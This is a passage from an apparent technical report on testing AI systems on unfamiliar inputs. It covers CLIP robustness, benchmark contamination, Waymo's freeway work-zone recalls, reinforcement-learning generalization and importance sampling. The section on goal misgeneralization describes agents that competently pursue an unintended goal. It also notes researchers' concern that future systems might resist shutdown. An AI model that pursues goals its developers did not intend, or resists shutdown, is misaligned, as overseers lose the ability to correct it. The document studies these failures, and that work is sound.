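| Objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet (ImageNet-A) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the people who built that set kept only pictures that a similar network had misclassified. The other rows don't have this flaw, and they raised the question of whether CLIP was robust because it learned from captions or because it had seen more kinds of pictures.

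In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP's robustness came from learning from captions or from the variety of its training pictures. They recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and used CLIP's method to train models on only those captioned photographs. The resulting models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so learning from captions was not enough to explain CLIP's robustness. The researchers concluded that the main cause was the variety of the training pictures.

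Varied training data might have helped CLIP by including near-copies of the test pictures, or by teaching it something more general. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) removed pictures from a large internet dataset until no test picture had a closer match there than in ImageNet's training set. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures still did well on most of the tests, so near-copies explain only part of CLIP's performance.

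But the remaining data still contained many drawings. In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural photographs, filtering out sketches, paintings and cartoons. Its accuracy on those styles was much lower than that of models that had seen some of them. The two results are compatible because CLIP needed to have seen some sketches, but not ones very similar to those in the test.

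CLIP's advantage over the accuracy predicted from ImageNet is partly an artefact, because ImageNet is the training distribution for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP. When Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) predicted accuracy on shifted inputs from tests on both models' training distributions, instead of from ImageNet alone, much of CLIP's advantage disappeared. CLIP's extra accuracy is still real for a user whose pictures include sketches. The artefact matters when someone wants to use CLIP's record as evidence of how it will handle a kind of input that its training data also lacked.

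CLIP's training data contained almost nothing resembling the handwritten digits of MNIST. Radford and colleagues found that the model classified only 88% of these digits correctly, which is worse than a very simple statistical model fitted to their raw pixels.

### Has scale made inputs less novel, or models better at novelty?

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five large training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. Bigger datasets therefore probably improve performance on rare concepts partly by including more examples of them, and each further improvement requires much more data than the last.

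*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025) examined how a language model's loss on one body of text predicts its loss on another. Using different training data changed this relation substantially, while changing the model's size or even its basic architecture generally did not.

There is also good evidence that models have improved on new problems. In July 2025, an experimental Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the organisers had kept secret until the contest. Its training data may have contained thousands of older olympiad problems, so this type of problem was probably familiar. ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, is designed to be more novel by using a different rule in each puzzle. Its organisers reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on puzzles kept out of public view, compared with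 5% for GPT-4o earlier that year. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public puzzles, so its score partly reflects practice with the format.

Other studies changed familiar material in small ways. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed leading models pictures such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe or an animal with an extra leg, and asked them to count the stripes or legs. The models were right 17% of the time on average, and most of their wrong answers gave the number in the familiar version. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the original method of solution no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems. Some of that drop may be because the altered problems were harder, which could lower scores even for a model trained on similar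 problems.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance. The method is still useful because the tester knows exactly what changed.

#### When the training data are secret

Anyone can search an open dataset for inputs similar to those in a test. The companies that make the strongest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence. One method is membership inference, which uses a model's responses to infer whether a given text was in its training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of this method on language models with public training data, where they could check the answers, and found that most did barely better than guessing.

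Tests are more reliable when they record each problem's publication date, because a problem published after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, though a similar one may have been. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems introduced by Jain, Han and colleagues in 2024, records these dates. Some models did much better on problems published before the models were released than on later ones, which suggests that they had already seen the older problems.

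Testers can also check for memorization by withholding information needed to solve the problem. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models descriptions of software bugs without the programs' code and asked which file contained each bug. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside that benchmark. The difference suggests that the models remembered some of the benchmark's projects.

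These methods can show that a particular high score is weak evidence about new inputs, but they cannot certify that an input is unfamiliar to a model. A vendor who wants credit for handling unfamiliar inputs could remove that doubt by letting an independent assessor search the training data for the kinds of input in the test.

### Waymo's freeway work zones

Benchmarks contain situations that researchers thought to include, but cars on public roads also encounter some that their developers handled badly or tested too little. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025, after its cars had driven on California freeways for years. Five months later, the cars began driving into work zones.

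On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones, according to Waymo's recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a May ride in which his car sped up in a work zone and police chased it.

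In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all those capable of driving on freeways without a driver. The filing leaves the cause field blank, but its description of the defect gives two possible explanations. The cars may sometimes have failed to recognise construction zones, or they may sometimes have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If they overweighted other hazards, a car might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them.

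According to the July version of the NHTSA filing, the remedy included new software that recognised work zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures for avoiding planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. All the driverless vehicles had the new software by June 29. Waymo said its return to freeways began on June 25, but Sataua reports that passenger rides came back gradually from late July, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described the return as just beginning on July 29.

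The remedy didn't solve the problem, and Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9.

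California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard" to public safety and said the ban would last until Waymo showed that its corrections worked, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. On November 19, it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It also filed a separate recall for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that, as of November 30, Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem but was still working on the closed-lane problem, and its only remedy for that was to keep the cars off freeways.

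#### How a good average can hide this

All of this is compatible with Waymo's strong overall crash record, which covers only surface streets. Adding freeway miles would have changed that record little, because none of the listed entries caused a crash.

A larger risk could also go unnoticed in the average. Suppose a fleet enters a closed lane once per million miles, and one entry in 200 causes a serious crash. That adds one serious crash per 200 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 43 serious crashes over that distance, so the fleet could still look much safer than people. The added risk would fall mostly on road workers, who spend whole shifts where the cars are most likely to fail. Their risk depends on the failure rate per closure, which is hard to infer from the fleet's average per mile.

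The case is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because Waymo hasn't published how many work zones its training data contained, and ramp signs and traffic cones are common objects. If a car saw the cones but gave another hazard more weight, training on more pictures of cones might not have helped. The record does show that years of freeway driving had not revealed or removed the problem before passengers rode on freeways, and that a fix aimed at this exact kind of situation was not enough.

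The available counts don't show whether the June software helped. The filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and press reports of the November filing give 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The totals are similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet later grew. Without knowing how many closures the cars encountered, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate for either period. Nor can anyone compare either rate with that of human drivers, who also drive into work zones.

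The absence of injuries is only slightly reassuring. Neither TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* nor the later reports describe any collision in the 24 entries. If the entries were independent, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about 12% on the chance of a collision per entry, with 95% confidence. But seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one region on one day, so the entries were not independent and the true limit is higher.

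Waymo is still testing on freeways with a specialist in each car, which lets it collect the missing data without leaving the decision to the software. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter the closed lane at fewer than one in 1,000 closures, it would need about 3,000 independently sampled closures in which no car entered the lane and no specialist had to step in to prevent it.

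## How does reinforcement learning test agents on situations they have not trained on?

Researchers who train agents in a simulator can create new situations whenever they like, yet for years most of them tested each agent in the same environment where it had trained. They usually used old Atari video games and published an agent's score in the game it had practised for millions of steps.

An agent can get a high score by memorising. An Atari game normally starts the same way every time and responds the same way to the same button presses, so a list of presses that works once will always work. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called Brute that searched for such lists without looking at the state of the game. At one time, Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

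Researchers had tried to stop agents from memorising their training games by adding randomness. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Zhang and colleagues tested such remedies on simple mazes, where agents gain points for collecting some objects and lose points for collecting others. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, then tested them on new ones. The best agents in every group reached the highest possible score on their training mazes. Their scores on new mazes varied widely, and agents trained on only ten mazes did badly.

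In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the value of each object in the training mazes with a probability of up to 50%. At 50%, an object's appearance gave no information about its value, so an agent could learn nothing that would help in a new maze. Agents trained on few mazes still came close to the highest possible score on them, which they could do only by memorising each maze. Sticky actions and random starting positions did not reliably prevent this memorisation, or reveal it when the researchers used them only during testing.

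*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reported how badly an agent that memorises its training levels can do on other levels. In one of the games tested, a simplified Zelda, the player has to find a key and reach a door without being killed. An agent trained on the first of five human-designed levels scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but on three of the other four it did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random. Agents trained on four of the levels scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

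### Holding out levels

The remedy is the held-out test described at the start, with levels in place of pictures. It usually works as follows:

1. A programmer writes a level generator, which turns a number called a seed into a level. The same seed always gives the same level.
2. The researcher chooses some seeds, for example 1 to 500, and trains the agent only on their levels.
3. The researcher freezes the agent, so that it cannot learn anything during the test.
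4. The frozen agent plays levels from other seeds.
5. The researcher reports the average score on both sets of levels. The training score minus the held-out score is the generalization gap.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game called CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not trained on. The character starts at the left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. It dies if it touches an obstacle. The researchers trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level in every episode. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent that trained on a new level every episode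 saw about two million levels and did best on the test levels.

CoinRun has 2^32 seeds (about 4.3 billion), but Cobbe and colleagues averaged each agent's score over only 10,000 episodes. That is enough to estimate a success rate to within about one percentage point, so statistical coverage of a generator like this one takes relatively few episodes.

The CoinRun experiments also showed that replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its scores on new levels more than the other standard remedies did, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found randomness unreliable in their mazes. Both results can be right, because randomness may discourage memorisation in one game and fail to prevent it in another. Finding out which has happened requires a test on new levels.

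Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI then extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, adding training levels eventually improved performance on the training levels too, apparently because what agents learned on some levels helped them with others.

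Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the Atari arrangement by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. In most games, the agents learned to complete the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

An agent can have a small gap and still do poorly on new levels. An agent that succeeds on 95% of training levels and 90% of new ones has a gap of 5 points. Another that succeeds on 60% of both has no gap, but it fails four times as often on new levels. In some Procgen games, the gap was small only because agents did poorly on both sets. A buyer therefore needs the score on new levels, and the gap is mainly useful to developers who want to know why that score is low.

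### New values and new combinations

Held-out levels from the same generator are new to the agent but still come from the training distribution, so testing on them does not measure how the agent performs on levels built another way.

Justesen and colleagues trained agents to play Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, on generated levels that became harder as the agents improved. The agents won 57% of their games on new, difficult levels from the generator, but none on five levels designed by people.

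*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several harder tests, which require a generator that can control each condition separately. In its example, an agent trains in some episodes where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in others where gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. The table shows what different test settings would measure.

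| Friction | Gravity | What is new to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | nothing about the physics |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the combination, though each value is familiar |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | a friction value below the training range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | both values, which are above the training range |

The same kinds of test could apply to a driving policy. If it had trained on dry roads at night and wet roads by day, a wet road at night would test it on a new combination of familiar conditions, while a road more slippery than any in training would test it on a new value of slipperiness.

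Kirk and colleagues expect values between those seen in training to be easiest, then new combinations of familiar values, then values beyond the training range. New categories are hardest because they have no position on a scale. An agent that has driven in light and moderate rain has some basis for handling heavy rain, but much less for snow. For tests beyond the training range, Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to produce the right behaviour without further assumptions or prior knowledge.

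A generator controlled only by seeds can't separate these cases. If a fifth of its levels have slippery floors and the agent fails on half of those, the overall score falls by ten percentage points, but the score doesn't show that the floors are the cause. To find out, the tester would have to label the levels afterwards or inspect the generator's inner workings. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that combine random details with conditions the researcher can set directly.

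#### What an extra assumption can buy

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, describe generalizing from only a few settings as impossible without enough structure and prior information. They train an agent at a single setting, such as a friction of 1, but as prior information they also give it the rate at which the physics and rewards change with friction. Engineers often know this rate because they have equations for the machine and are unsure only of the numbers in them.

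The method uses the rate to draw a straight-line approximation of what would happen at nearby settings, and trains the agent on these invented experiences. Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the error in the predicted long-run reward is at most

K × (distance from the training setting)²

where K depends on how sharply the physics and rewards curve, how much later rewards count, and how abruptly the policy changes its actions. If the guarantee allows an error of 1 point at a friction of 0.9, it allows 4 points at 0.8 and 25 points at 0.5. The proof also requires smooth physics. A tyre that suddenly loses its grip violates that condition, and a driver would most want the guarantee to hold in exactly that case.

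### From simulators to robots

Training a physical robot is slow and can cause damage, so developers often train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot. The simulator never matches reality exactly. Its floor may be too smooth, its motors too quick and its camera images too clean. A policy that has adapted closely to these details can fail on the real robot.

Domain randomization prepares a policy for unfamiliar conditions by varying the simulator during training. At the start of each episode, a program picks the friction, object weights, colours or lighting at random from a wide range. Training therefore favours behaviour that works across the range over behaviour that depends on one value. Developers hope the policy will then handle the physical world as it would another random variation of the simulator.

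Training in randomized simulations has worked in practice. Justesen and colleagues cite a robotic arm that learned to grasp objects in such simulations and then grasped them in realistic settings, and an aircraft that flew indoors after training in a simulator with crude, randomly varied surfaces.

Domain randomization widens the training distribution to prepare an agent for a shift, so it can help only with conditions the developer thought to vary. Most of this work varies how a scene looks, which is easier to program than varying how objects move. Wider ranges also make training slower and harder. In 2019, OpenAI introduced a version that adjusts the range automatically based on the agent's performance. Other researchers train for the worst setting in a declared set, which is the training counterpart of the distributionally robust bound described earlier.

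A million successful episodes in a simulator do not bound the failure rate of the physical robot. A real camera produces images that the simulator may never produce, so the density ratio between real and simulated images may be unbounded. Simulator tests are still useful for rejecting bad policies with little effort, since a robot arm that drops one simulated cup in ten will probably drop real ones too.

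Some evidence suggests that tests in simulators overstate how well agents generalize. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents generalized well in simulated environments once their training was varied enough, but overfitted more when their observations came from natural images. It suggests this is because simulated scenes probably contain little noise and few misleading patterns for an agent to learn.

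### Language-model agents in new environments

A language model can also act as an agent. A program gives it a description of the situation, carries out the action it writes, and returns the result as text. Developers can train the model by rewarding it for completing tasks. For such an agent, a new environment may have different rules, vocabulary and permitted actions, a much larger change than a new CoinRun level.

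Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how well this training transfers across five environments: WebShop, a simulated shopping site; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a game about making items; ALFWorld, a set of household chores; and BabyAI, where the agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in all five. The table shows how much training changed each model's average score, out of 100.

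| Trained on | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the models gained 46 points in the environment where they trained and about 3 points in each of the others. The 3-point average includes some large gains and losses. The 7B model gained 18 points on WebShop after training on SearchQA, probably because both tasks require searching, but fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Training lowered the score in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and different test environment.

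Xi and colleagues argue that the score on WebShop fell because BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent came to depend on that list. This may be part of the explanation, but the 3B model trained with the same list and rose from 15.3 to 28.4 on WebShop. A tester who had tried only this smaller model would have expected training on BabyAI to improve WebShop scores.

Agents had far less difficulty with new tasks in a familiar environment. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer could truthfully report this as success on harder, unseen tasks, and a buyer might mistake it for evidence of how the model would perform on other websites.

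#### Which training environments do less damage elsewhere?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for features of a training environment that preserve performance in other environments. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments, WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The base model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first trained it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the other three.

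All 12 scores in the other environments fell. The table gives the average fall and two measures of each training environment. One is the average length of the text describing each situation, a proxy for how much information the agent has to process. The other is the average number of steps per attempt, a proxy for how much planning the tasks require. Failed attempts count as 50 steps.

| Trained on | Characters per situation | Steps per attempt | Average change in the other three (points) |
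|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Agents lost the least ability when they trained in the two environments that combined long descriptions with long tasks. Realism mattered less than one might expect, since training on an abstract box puzzle preserved more ability than training on realistic household chores. But four environments are very few for separating two causes, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

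The amount of training also matters. The model had improved by only 20 points on SciWorld, compared with 61 on ALFWorld, so it may have lost less elsewhere partly because it had changed less. When the researchers checked this by training for longer on SciWorld and Sokoban, the average loss elsewhere grew to 4.0 and 4.7 points, respectively. The loss from Sokoban then matched the loss from WebShop, although the model had gained 68 points on Sokoban and only 29 on WebShop.

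A more direct experiment added irrelevant text to the situations during training, such as a remark about the colour of a wall. This improved 11 of 15 scores in other environments and lowered three. After training on WebShop, for example, the score on ALFWorld was 25.8 with the extra text and 17.0 without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that richer descriptions help. But the extra text also varied between situations, so the benefit may have come from variety, as in domain randomization, rather than length.

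They also found that a change can improve an agent in its training environment but make it worse elsewhere, so a developer who tests only in the training environment may choose the agent that generalizes worse. In one comparison, they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it acted. Its success rate rose from 73% to 77% on ALFWorld, where it trained, but fell from 15.2% to 0.8% on WebShop.

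The two studies differ on whether training in one environment usually helps or harms performance in others. One likely reason is that Liu's model had already been trained in three of the four environments, and further training made it lose some of what it had learned. Liu's experiment therefore measures how well a model keeps old skills at least as much as how well it handles unfamiliar situations.

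These models are all much smaller than the ones leading companies sell, so the size of the gains and losses is a poor guide to current products. A large model trained in hundreds of environments may well transfer better. Xi and colleagues found that training on all five of their environments together gave strong results in each. But training in many environments makes it harder to find one that is held out, and an outsider can't identify one without knowing where the model trained.

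### An agent that competently does the wrong thing

The failures so far could all come from a lack of skill. An agent can also fail by keeping its skills in a new situation but using them for something its developers did not want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

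Their best-known experiment used CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The CoinRun agent's training had rewarded two rules equally, "get the coin" and "go right". Testing on ordinary CoinRun levels could not distinguish these rules, however many levels were used, just as daytime pictures could not distinguish the two detectors that differ only at night.

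Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going every time, which supports the explanation that it had learned to move right.

#### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

The researchers also proposed a formal definition. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule that serves no goal. For each explanation, they average over the possibilities:

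P(path if pursuing a goal) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(path given that goal)

P(path if following a fixed rule) = sum over rules of P(rule) × P(path given that rule)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is not. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues compared an agent that walked straight to where the goal used to be with one that got lost when its starting point changed. They calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that the first agent was pursuing a goal and 7% that the second was. They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on which goals the researcher considers plausible beforehand.

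The distinction matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. An incompetent delivery robot might get stuck on a kerb, but a skilled one that has learned to reach the delivery point quickly, because the quick route was always clear in training, might force its way through a crowd. Langosco and colleagues worry most about future systems that are capable enough to resist being shut down. Their experiments involve only simple games and do not show that such systems would acquire goals that lead them to resist.

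#### Why an average score can miss it

*CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still collected it in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent did not steer toward the coin, but often ran into it on the way to the end of the level. Without the baseline, a tester might have concluded that the agent had learned to pursue the coin but did so imperfectly.

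The problem is even harder to see if moved coins are rare. If 2% of test levels have a moved coin, an agent that ignores the coin but still hits it in 55.5% of those levels loses only 0.9 percentage points overall, which a tester could easily attribute to ordinary mistakes. Reporting the results for those levels separately would make the problem visible.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when only 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level. That was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in the level, including places where no training coin had been.

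A little variety in training is not always enough. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region near that corner, the mouse still tended to head for the corner, and it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

All these remedies depend on someone noticing that two features always occur together. Combinatorial testing would have caught the original CoinRun failure if the tester had listed the coin's position as a condition. The 100,000 training levels varied in many other ways, but that variety did not prevent the failure.

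In a new situation, it isn't always clear which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered. Before a tester can count this as a failure, the developer has to say what the agent was supposed to do.

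### How many environments make a sample?

A test on 10,000 new CoinRun levels has a sample size of 10,000 for claims about levels from CoinRun's generator. For a claim that an agent copes with new environments in general, the sample size is the number of different environments tested, which here is one.

The number of test environments is usually small. Suppose an agent trains in one of Xi's five environments and performs acceptably in the other four. Even if those four were drawn at random from the environments where people will use the agent, we could conclude from the zero-failure formula only that it fails in fewer than 53% of those environments. If it passed in 16 new environments, the number of games in Procgen, the limit would be 17%. Kirk and colleagues list 55 environments suitable for testing generalization, and an agent that passed in all 55 without having trained in any of them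 could still fail in up to 5% of environments. Running more episodes in each environment would not lower these limits.

Researchers choose environments that need few resources to run and are easy to score. They don't sample them at random, and nobody has a list of all future environments to sample from. The levels in these tests also come from a generator that doesn't target the agent's weaknesses, whereas an opponent would search for them.

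A developer can get a stronger result by making a narrower claim. For example, the maker of a warehouse robot could declare a range of floor friction, loads of up to 20 kilograms and aisles at least two metres wide, and say how often each condition occurs. A tester could then draw 3,000 simulated episodes from that distribution. If the robot completed them all, the tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate in the simulator was below 1 in 1,000. That rate would cover the whole distribution, including combinations of conditions absent from the robot's training. The tester would still need trials on a physical robot to check the simulator, and separate tests for any feature that had never varied, such as the position of the loading dock.

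## Can deliberate search or formal proof do what random testing cannot?

Random tests mostly repeat ordinary situations, so they take a long time to reach a rare failure. A tester who suspects where a system is weak can test mostly there instead. The raw count of failures will then overstate the failure rate, but weighting each result by its density ratio corrects this. This method, called importance sampling, uses the same weights as the correction for a move to a new city, except that here the tester chooses the test distribution.

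Suppose glare appears in 1 of every 1,000 pictures, and a pedestrian detector fails on 1% of pictures with glare and on no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a random test of 10,000 pictures has a 90% chance of finding no failure. The tester instead takes half of the 10,000 pictures from those with glare. Each of these gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The detector fails on about 50 of them, and the estimated failure rate is

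50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

Random testing would need about 5 million pictures to find as many failures.

The method is much less reliable if the tester has guessed wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the detector also fails on 1 in 100,000 pictures without glare, which doubles its true failure rate. The estimate is still right on average over many tests, but the 5,000 test pictures without glare have a 95% chance of containing no such failure, so the tester will usually report half the true rate. In the other 5% of tests, one failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate.

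Importance sampling also helps little when the tester finds no failures. If all 10,000 pictures pass, the tester can use the 5,000 without glare to bound the failure rate on glare-free pictures at 6 in 10,000. A random test of the same size would have given a bound of 3 in 10,000. To claim a lower rate, the tester has to assume that failures occur mainly in glare.

### Searching for failures in simulated agents

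In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict where failures were likely. They tested agents that drove a simulated car around computer-generated tracks and agents that kept a simulated human body standing. A typical standing agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used.

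Such an agent falls too rarely for a network to learn the pattern from its falls alone, so the researchers used records of earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often during training. To find a failure, their program drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent from the one the network rated most dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, it ran the agent from a wider range of starting conditions and reweighted the results. The table shows how many episodes each task took. An estimate counted as successful if it had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

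| | Car | Standing body |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the failure rate, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

Guided search needed about 3,000 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in the standing agent, but only 34 times fewer to estimate its failure rate. The reduction was smaller for the failure rate because estimating it requires sampling from all the agent's weak spots rather than finding just one.

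Guided testing also helped choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the standing agent, so it could not rank them. Guided testing selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. They also searched only within the starting conditions of the training distribution, so the search finds rare failures on familiar kinds of input.

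### Driving tests with dangerous traffic

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to a real self-driving car in a 2023 *Nature* study. The car drives on a test track among virtual vehicles, which perform dangerous manoeuvres far more often than real drivers do. The researchers trained these vehicles on driving data, removing the long uneventful stretches and keeping moments such as another driver running a red light. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the system can reduce the required test miles by 99.99%.

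*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator that builds on this work, and puts the speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times. A crash rate that would take 100 million road miles to measure would then take 1,000 to 100,000 test miles.

TeraSim starts with ordinary traffic fitted to recorded driving, then adds hazardous events. Each event has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a vehicle that comes within 20 metres of another travelling at least 5 metres per second slower may rear-end it. Other events include pedestrians who step into the road and construction zones that close one lane or the whole road. A trained controller adjusts how often the events occur as the traffic around the test car changes.

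A simulator like this could have tested Waymo's software on thousands of lane closures before passengers rode on freeways. But it could have exposed the problem only if the simulated closures were enough like real ones. The estimated crash rate also depends on how often the simulator makes each hazard occur. If simulated drivers run red lights a tenth as often as real ones, the estimated rate of crashes from that cause will be about a tenth of the true rate, and running more simulated miles will not reveal the error. Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by matching the simulator's overall accident rate to real crash statistics. But those statistics mostly describe human drivers, and people may react differently to a driverless car that stops where no human would.

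### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model's failures can be rare because few users send the requests that cause them, or because the model chooses its words partly at random and responds harmfully to a common request in only one of thousands of answers. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day.

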